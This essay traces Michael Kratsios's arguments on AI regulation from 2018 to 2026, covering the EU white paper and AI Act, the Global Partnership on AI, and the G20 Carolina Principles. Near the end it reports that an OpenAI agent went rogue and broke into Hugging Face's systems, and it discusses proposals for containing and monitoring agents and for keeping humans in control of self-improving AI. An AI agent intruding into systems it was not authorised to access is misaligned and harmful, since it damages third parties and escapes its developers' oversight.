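Other writers objected to describing AI as a race at all. In the WIRED essay *The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All* (2018), Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer warned that a technological split between the United States and China would be dangerous in itself, and wanted the two governments to look for areas where they could cooperate.

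Researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI worried more specifically that competition would lead developers to take less care. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build a very powerful AI. A team that takes less care is more likely to finish first, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each team fears a rival's victory. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh added that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet, because it discourages careful deliberation and cooperation.

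In Lisbon, Kratsios presented a Chinese lead as a threat to everyone's freedom, which was the kind of rhetoric these researchers feared. But their model also offers some support for his case. If only one team has to be careful, it is more likely to lose to a careless one, so a rule that binds only the democracies could leave the least cautious developer ahead. Under the model, the remedy would be an agreement covering all the competitors, which neither Kratsios's policy nor European law offered. The model also assumes a single decisive prize. That assumption poorly fits the products Kratsios was discussing in 2019, such as drones and diagnostic software, where many companies can succeed and a failure is usually local.

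He was also inconsistent about how close the race was. In February 2020 he told an audience in Washington that American AI research had the "most highly cited papers" and the "most investment by the private sector", according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Progress on AI and Quantum Computing Will Best China* (2020). The previous November, The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks* had noted that some analysts put China ahead by many measures. If Kratsios was right about the American lead, the United States had some room to regulate without losing it. He would have answered that light regulation was one reason for the lead, and he did list a "low-regulatory environment" among America's strengths. But his main example that day was a quantum computing laboratory in Santa Barbara that the government had funded before Google took it over,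 which is better evidence for public research funding than for light regulation.

### What the European white paper proposed

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its white paper on February 19, 2020. The paper was a consultation document and created no duties. In it, the Commission concluded that new AI legislation "may be needed" and described what it might look like.

The Commission proposed two tests for deciding whether an AI application was high-risk, and an application generally had to meet both. First, it had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list all these sectors, and officials would review the list from time to time. Second, the particular use had to be risky, for example because it could injure someone or affect a person's legal rights. The Commission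 gave the example of a hospital's appointment system, which is used in a risky sector but would not normally be dangerous enough to regulate.

Some uses would be high-risk in any sector: recruitment, decisions affecting workers' rights, and intrusive surveillance, including remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The table shows how the tests apply to several cases.

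| Application | Listed sector? | Risky use? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment scheduling | Yes | No | No |
| Software that looks for tumors in scans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screening of job applicants | Does not matter | Always | Yes |
| Facial recognition of passers-by | Does not matter | Always | Yes |
| Decisions on credit cards | Only if the law lists banking | Yes | Depends on the list |
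| Music recommendations | No | No | No |

A weakness of the design is that a harmful use in an unlisted sector could escape the new duties until someone amended the list. Officials used the rejection of a credit card application to illustrate human oversight of high-risk systems, but they did not include banking among their example sectors.

Companies with high-risk AI systems would have to train them on sufficiently broad and representative data, keep records of the data and how they built the systems, and explain what the systems could and could not do. The systems would have to be accurate and resistant to attack, and people would have to oversee them. Remote biometric identification would face additional requirements. Companies, wherever they were based, would generally have to show that they complied before putting a product on the market. Makers of other AI systems could volunteer to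 meet the requirements and earn a quality label.

### "Clumsily": the objection and the replies

Kratsios responded the next day, February 20, at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. According to Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe’s AI Principles Clumsy Compared to U.S*, he said that the Commission "clumsily attempts to bucket" every AI technology as high-risk or not. He called this approach "all-or-nothing" and argued for a spectrum. He said some kinds of AI would need "heavy regulatory scrutiny", which the United States was prepared to apply, while many others needed a little or none. He wanted regulation to depend on risk, use and sector, because an autonomous vehicle needs different rules from a medical diagnostic tool.

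He was right that there were two classes and that the new mandatory duties would apply to only one of them. The European Commission mentioned in the white paper that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban, but it did not adopt that scheme.

Kratsios was wrong about what the classes meant. He described the rule for the lower class as "you don't have to do anything", but the Commission had written that such applications would remain "entirely subject to already existing EU-rules", which include product safety, data protection and discrimination law. The Commission also sorted applications rather than technologies, and it did so by sector and use, two of the three criteria that Kratsios recommended. Requirements also varied within the high-risk class. A person might have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it took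 effect, but could review a credit card refusal afterward, and a driverless car might need only a stop button. He could fairly have objected that the threshold for a check before sale was too abrupt.

Aaron Cooper, vice president for global policy at BSA, a software industry group, told Nextgov that "those aren't unusual buckets". The FDA already has special procedures for software in medical devices because of the risks involved. Cooper thought it was too early to know whether the American and European approaches would diverge, since the white paper was only a foundation for discussion. Because he represented companies that the rules might burden, his view is harder to dismiss as enthusiasm for regulation.

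Agustin Huerta, a vice president at the technology company Globant, was more critical of Washington. He considered Europe's 2019 ethics guidelines far more developed than the American principles and saw "too much focus on leading the industry" at the expense of protecting citizens from bias. He also argued that the United States could not regulate AI well without stronger data laws, because it had few outside healthcare. This challenges Kratsios's reliance on existing law, which works only where that law is adequate, though it would not justify the two-class scheme if that scheme was badly designed.

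Crumpler shared the worry about having only two risk classes. He thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many moderately risky systems would face disproportionate requirements, and feared that their makers might avoid the European market. His certainty seems excessive, since the test of use was meant to keep such systems out of the high-risk class, and cep, a European think tank, praised the Commission for considering both the application and its sector. But Crumpler also called the white paper a "promising template" and dismissed the American draft as "vague principles" and deference to industry. He wanted Washington to respond with its own graduated system with real requirements, such as audits of algorithms and reviews of training data. Kratsios had described the spectrum of risk without saying what rules should apply at any point on it.

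### Joining the Global Partnership on AI

Three months later Kratsios joined a European-backed initiative that the administration had resisted. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) recounts that Canada and France announced plans in December 2018 for an international panel on AI, modeled on the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. The panel became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), and by early 2020 the United States was the only G7 country refusing to take part.

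Kratsios said in Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics* that the administration had found the plan "overly focused on regulation" and not focused enough on research and commercial use. The administration had also feared that the plan would conflict with the OECD AI Principles, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020). The United States joined on May 28, 2020, after a year of negotiations that changed the group's scope. Kratsios said in Associated Press' *US Joins International AI Panel* that American negotiators had insisted that the group would not set standards or make policy.

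He had justified the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* article the day before. In the opening, reproduced in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he contrasted American and Chinese uses of AI in the coronavirus pandemic. American laboratories were using it to look for treatments, and the FDA had approved an AI tool that helped detect the virus in lung scans. The Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using it to find and punish critics and to assign people color codes that determined who could go out. He wrote that nations faced "a stark choice" between these visions and that the partnership was an opportunity to shape AI around shared values.

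Kratsios told Bloomberg that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), like an earlier agreement on 5G security, was meant to set limits on Chinese companies expanding abroad. It is hard to see how it could, since GPAI would study AI and make recommendations, and China was not a member. He also told the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying to shape United Nations standards on facial recognition and surveillance. That was a good reason for the democracies to write competing standards, but Kratsios had made sure that GPAI would not write any.

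Membership did give American officials and experts a place in the discussion. Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University, pointed out that American companies might have to follow rules made by the other G7 countries whether or not the United States took part. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2020) issued its founding statement on June 15 in the name of the European Union and 14 countries, including India, Mexico and South Korea.

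The argument over European rules continued after Kratsios's term. On January 22, 2021, two days after Biden took office, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for a digital rule book written with the United States and "valid worldwide". CSIS's *What's Ahead for a Cooperative Regulatory Agenda on Artificial Intelligence?*, published soon afterward, repeats much of Kratsios's case, including the criticism that the Commission's plans were too general and the warning about China. It also says that a few catastrophic risks, such as an attack on the electrical grid or on a network of self-driving cars, could require narrow rules in advance. It recommends that Washington take up von der Leyen's offer and negotiate.

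## How the arguments fared after Kratsios left office and returned, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, three months after Kratsios left the White House, and the European Union adopted it in 2024. In 2020 he had criticized an earlier plan for having only two classes of risk, and the Act has four. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must meet a list of requirements before selling them. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act places no new duties on most other AI.

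The draft had a different weakness, closer to one Kratsios had warned of in 2018, when he said that regulators would never keep up with researchers. The Commission had sorted AI by its use, but a large language model has no single use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was still under negotiation, lawmakers had to add separate duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to document how they built a model, and those with the most powerful models have also had to test for severe risks and report serious incidents. The episode supports Kratsios on how quickly a rule can go out of date, although lawmakers fixed the bill before passing it.

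Kratsios was still criticizing the Act in July 2025, in a conversation that CSIS published as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He said the Europeans used "antiquated" buckets of high and low risk, but that description was no longer fair. His better point was that Europe had written one law for AI in every industry, while he wanted the regulators of medicine, cars and finance each to handle AI in their own field. But the two approaches differ less than he suggested, because under the Act the bodies that already check medical devices also check the AI inside them.

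Kratsios also objected to the Commission's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. He said it put American companies "over the barrel of a gun", since a company that refused to sign would face the Act itself. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but a company that doesn't sign still has legal duties under the Act and must show that it meets them in some other way. Kratsios acknowledged that most companies would go along because Europe has "a big market", which is the Brussels effect he had left out of his 2019 argument.

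In November 2025 the Commission gave Kratsios more grounds for criticism by proposing to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. These were due in August 2026 and would be delayed to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Kratsios had already spoken at CSIS of Europe's "inability to actually implement the act".

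### Have European rules slowed AI?

Most of what the Act's opponents say about its effects is assertion. Elon Musk told G20 officials in September 2026 that EU policy "inhibits progress" (Rozen and Whittington, Reuters), and Kratsios has said much the same for years. Nobody could have measured the effect of the high-risk duties by then, since even on the original timetable they would have applied for only a month.

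The closest available measurement of how European rules affect innovation concerns an older law, the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave the market and halved the arrival of new ones. This large effect makes Kratsios's general claim more believable. But phone apps cost much less to make and abandon than leading AI models, and a count of apps doesn't measure any gains in privacy. Europe was also behind in AI before the AI Act, so its present position is poor evidence of the Act's effect.

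### Back in office

The US government had also moved somewhat toward regulation. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Senate confirmed Kratsios as director of OSTP on March 25 by 74 votes to 25, according to Physics Today.

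At CSIS, Kratsios called Biden's requirements "weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing". The order's threshold was somewhat arbitrary, because it was based on the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But a company that crossed it had to report and did not have to wait for permission. Kratsios also said that fear had led almost all of the previous administration's AI decisions, and that its officials were "manically obsessed with existential risk", the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future.

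Much of Kratsios's position in 2025 was unchanged from 2018. He argued that the FDA should regulate AI in diagnostics and the Department of Transportation should regulate it in vehicles, because they know those industries. He anticipated the objection that such agencies lack the capacity and answered, "yes, they do and they will over time get better at it." The response to the 2020 memo gives reason for doubt, since most agencies, including the Department of Transportation, still had not posted the required plans long after the deadline.

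His view of speculative danger had changed more. He had once dismissed "imaginary beasts", but he now called it "critically important" for the government to evaluate whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In the testing he described, a biologist tries to get dangerous answers out of a model. He thought the government was suited to this work because its national laboratories employ such experts. But he insisted that these risks should not drive all of AI policy, and said they were one of about 90 concerns in the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy.

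This was a real concession, because Kratsios did not wait to be shown an attack before making it. It also exposed a gap in the sector-by-sector approach. A general-purpose model that explains how to culture a pathogen is not a medical device or a vehicle, and no existing regulator licenses it. The 2020 memo had given agencies no guidance on general AI. Kratsios's answer in 2025 was to have the government measure the danger, but he did not say who could act if the government found that the danger was serious.

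The other large change was commercial. In his first term, he said, he had spent "far too much time" trying to persuade foreign ministers to remove Huawei equipment, and had found that the United States had no attractive package to offer in its place. He now wanted to sell allies chips, cloud services, models and applications together, with loans from federal development banks. He reasoned that governments would soon run tax, health and permit systems on AI, and that it would be "a huge problem" if the model they ran on was not American. This is a more practical version of the values argument he made in Lisbon, since a supplier gains influence over a customer that depends on it. The plan is less consistent with his 2019 promise that government would not pick winners, because public lenders would be backing a particular set of national suppliers.

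### State laws and the speech in New Delhi

Kratsios also wanted a single national policy at home. He told CSIS that a startup could not easily comply with different AI laws in California and Colorado, while a giant company had the lawyers to do it. He acknowledged that there was "not as much as you think you could do alone from the executive branch" and said the real solution lay with Congress, which had just dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

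Trump went ahead without it on December 11, 2025, signing an order that the administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI". He told the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and told Kratsios and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, to draft a law for Congress that would override many of them. The 2020 memo had suggested that agencies might use their powers against burdensome state laws. The new order was far more aggressive, but a president still could not cancel a state law by signing an order.

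In February 2026 Kratsios led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He had never liked international rules, but in his first term he had joined the OECD's principles and the Global Partnership on AI to influence them. Now he dismissed such efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

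He also changed his account of where tyranny might come from, which in Lisbon in 2019 had been Beijing. In New Delhi he did not name China, and warned that "bureaucratic management and centralization", pursued in the name of safety, could turn AI into a tool of tyrannical control. The worry has some basis, since a body that had to approve every model would have great power over what people can say and know. But safety tests for bioweapons, which he supported, do not require such a body.

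Elsewhere in the speech he was more moderate than the headline quote suggests. He said that a lack of public trust and uncertainty about the rules were the two things holding back AI in America. He called policies to protect the public interest, including regulation, "necessary" to earn that trust. The administration wanted a national law that protected children, intellectual property and workers. To reduce the uncertainty, he proposed updating the rules that industries already had.

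### The Carolina Principles

The United States used its 2026 G20 presidency to put Kratsios's approach into an international text. He and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, hosted ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on September 1 and 2. "Policymakers do not need to approach each innovation in isolation," Kratsios told them, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

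*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) never mentions AI by name. The ministers begin by telling governments to learn from how older technologies developed under the policies of their day, much as Kratsios did in 2018 with the telephone and the airplane. Their aims are then grouped by stage, from the laboratory to the customer. The first group covers research funding, and the second covers trials, including regulatory "sandboxes", in which a company can test a product under supervision with some of the usual rules suspended. The ministers say governments should use the results to write or revise regulation, which was also the purpose of the 2017 drone program.

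The aims on adoption are closest to the 2020 memo. Under these aims, governments should apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and focus any new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. They should set performance standards without dictating the technical means. When they weigh a rule, they should consider what would be lost by delaying or forgoing a technology, "among other factors". Vought had told agencies to do nearly all of this in the memo, but the ministers left out his presumption in favor of any AI that lowers overall risk and his ban on a precautionary approach.

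The published G20 principles also contain no clause against creating new AI regulators. Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. A Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), describes the principles as calling on countries to avoid new regulators. Either the negotiators dropped the clause or officials told reporters what they had wanted in the text rather than what was agreed.

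The principles are not binding, and their qualifications make them easy to sign. Ministers are to apply them flexibly, with respect for each country's legal framework and "national sovereignty". The European Union could argue that the AI Act deals with novel problems, and so endorse the principles without changing the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology, praised innovation afterward but told Bloomberg that governments needed to prepare together for new threats, such as recent attacks by rogue AI models. Canada had gone to the meeting to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety".

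### What China's support means

Kratsios told reporters on September 1 that the Chinese government had signed. He gave them no copy of the document, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Rozen and Whittington's request for comment. Firmer evidence came the next day, when Lutnick announced that all the G20 nations had endorsed the principles. The Star's report named China and Russia among them. In their joint statement (G20, 2026), the ministers summarized the principles and said they aimed to build their own policies "informed by" them. The Chinese financial news service Yicai confirmed that the meeting had issued this statement (*二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行*, 2026). The remaining step was adoption by the G20's leaders at their December summit in Florida.

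Yicai did not mention the Carolina Principles by name. It reported that Jiang Chenghua, a Chinese vice minister of commerce, had called at the meeting for a global system of AI governance, with the United Nations as the main channel for setting standards. Kratsios had rejected almost exactly this in New Delhi. China accepted the text while arguing for the opposite policy, which suggests that the text committed China to little.

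A researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai attacked the American position in a commentary for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026) ("The Carolina Principles hide America's self-interest"). The researcher argued that Washington wanted light rules abroad so that American companies could sell there cheaply, while it kept its most advanced chips from China. Developing countries might adopt AI sooner under this arrangement, the researcher wrote, but could end up dependent on foreign suppliers. Kratsios had been open about the commercial motive, saying he wanted the whole world using American technology. The point about dependence is a fair challenge to his promise in New Delhi of "real AI sovereignty", since that sovereignty would be built largely from American parts.

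China's signature is awkward for the case Kratsios made in 2019 and 2020, when he presented light regulation as the way for democracies to stay ahead of an authoritarian rival. If that rival also endorses light regulation, then how lightly a government regulates is no guide to whether it respects freedom, because a state can leave its AI companies alone and still use their products to watch its citizens.

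The competitive part of the argument has also weakened. Light-touch regulation gives a country an advantage only while other countries regulate more heavily, and China has not been a light regulator. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, mainly to control the chatbots' output. Yet Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have become increasingly capable competitors to American ones, as Rozen and Whittington noted. Advance regulation has evidently not stopped Chinese developers from catching up, though they might have moved faster without it.

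None of this affects his claims that China uses AI for repression and that the leading supplier gains influence, but the link he drew from those claims to a particular policy on regulation has weakened. His tone had also changed. In Lisbon he had accused Beijing of "twisting technology", while in Chapel Hill he described his meeting with his Chinese counterpart as "great".

### Advance checks at home

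While Kratsios was urging other countries to hold back, the administration was adopting checks of its own. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security". Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the Commerce Department's testing center already did. It was also unclear whether the center could go on publishing its findings. The same month, the government temporarily barred foreigners, including those in allied countries, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg took this as a sign that Washington did not want models capable of powerful cyberattacks to reach its adversaries. The government was restricting a product because of what someone might do with it, which is the kind of precaution Kratsios had opposed.

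*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that by September the White House had also finished a framework for reviewing some of the most advanced models before release, but had not published it. The Commerce Department has run such reviews, which are voluntary, on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that the testing center's duties, including its agreements with the companies, have no basis in statute. A later administration could therefore drop them, and a company could withdraw.

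Kratsios has been directly involved with this center, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute and Lutnick renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kratsios said at CSIS that he wanted it to work on the science of measuring models, which he considered an unsolved problem. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump ordered the government on September 29, 2026 to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

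In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the center with him. Three of its senior officials were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, raised concerns about the center's independence and said that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If these reports are right, Kratsios was helping to supervise a center that no longer made its results public, although he had earlier asked for a shared science of measurement.

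His influence over the rest of the policy is less clear. A person familiar with the administration's thinking described OSTP to Curi as a shop of "thinkers", without Commerce's powers. Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team." Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Trump created the force in early October, with 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, led it, and its members included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

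*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a divided group. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael feared that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Curi did not place Kratsios in either camp. Wiles has since left her post, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that her departure left a gap in coordination. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that one option before the task force was an industry-run self-regulatory body. Such a body would revive the concern about regulatory capture that the Foundation for American Innovation raised in 2020.

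### Calls for firmer rules, and the reply

Some of the pressure came from Kratsios's own guests. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke to officials by video on the day of the G20 meeting that Kratsios organized and urged them to set up safety tests for AI systems. A United Nations panel had recently warned that AI was developing faster than science or policy could follow. An OpenAI agent, a program that works with little human supervision, had also gone rogue and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

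That break-in meets the test Kratsios set, because it was a specific harm that had already happened. Laws against hacking mainly target people who break in on purpose, so they fit poorly when a company's software breaks in without being told to. A rule on how developers contain and monitor their agents could therefore count as regulation of a "novel" problem under the Carolina Principles.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that would require leading developers to assess their models' risks and accept outside testers, some based inside the companies. The law would let the government stop a dangerous training run. It would also require a developer with a much stronger new model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause. The waiting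 period is meant to address a danger that Kratsios's method handles badly, in which AI speeds up its own development and leaves too little time to learn from one mistake before the next.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, raised the same danger on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office. He warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction, and asked governments to agree that people must always remain in control. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to seek a compact there on human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting. Burnham would be asking the G20 for considerably more than the Carolina Principles, for which Kratsios won support there.

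The administration's main reply is that fixed rules would soon be obsolete. Scott Kupor, co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi that the worst approach would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it. He and other officials prefer outside audits and reports to company boards, reasoning that directors who ignored the findings would risk liability under securities law. Sacks told the G20 ministers that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI, and he later called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the leading companies.

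Europe's trouble with general-purpose models shows that Kupor's worry is reasonable, but it applies best to laws that list technologies or set numerical thresholds. Amodei is mostly asking for procedures. A duty to let outsiders test a model does not become outdated when the model improves, because the testers can change their tests. Securities law protects investors, so it gives a company little reason to prevent harm to other people unless that harm also threatens its share price. Sacks's charge deserves some weight because a large developer can afford testing more easily than a small one, but Amodei's rules would bind only frontier developers, including his own company.
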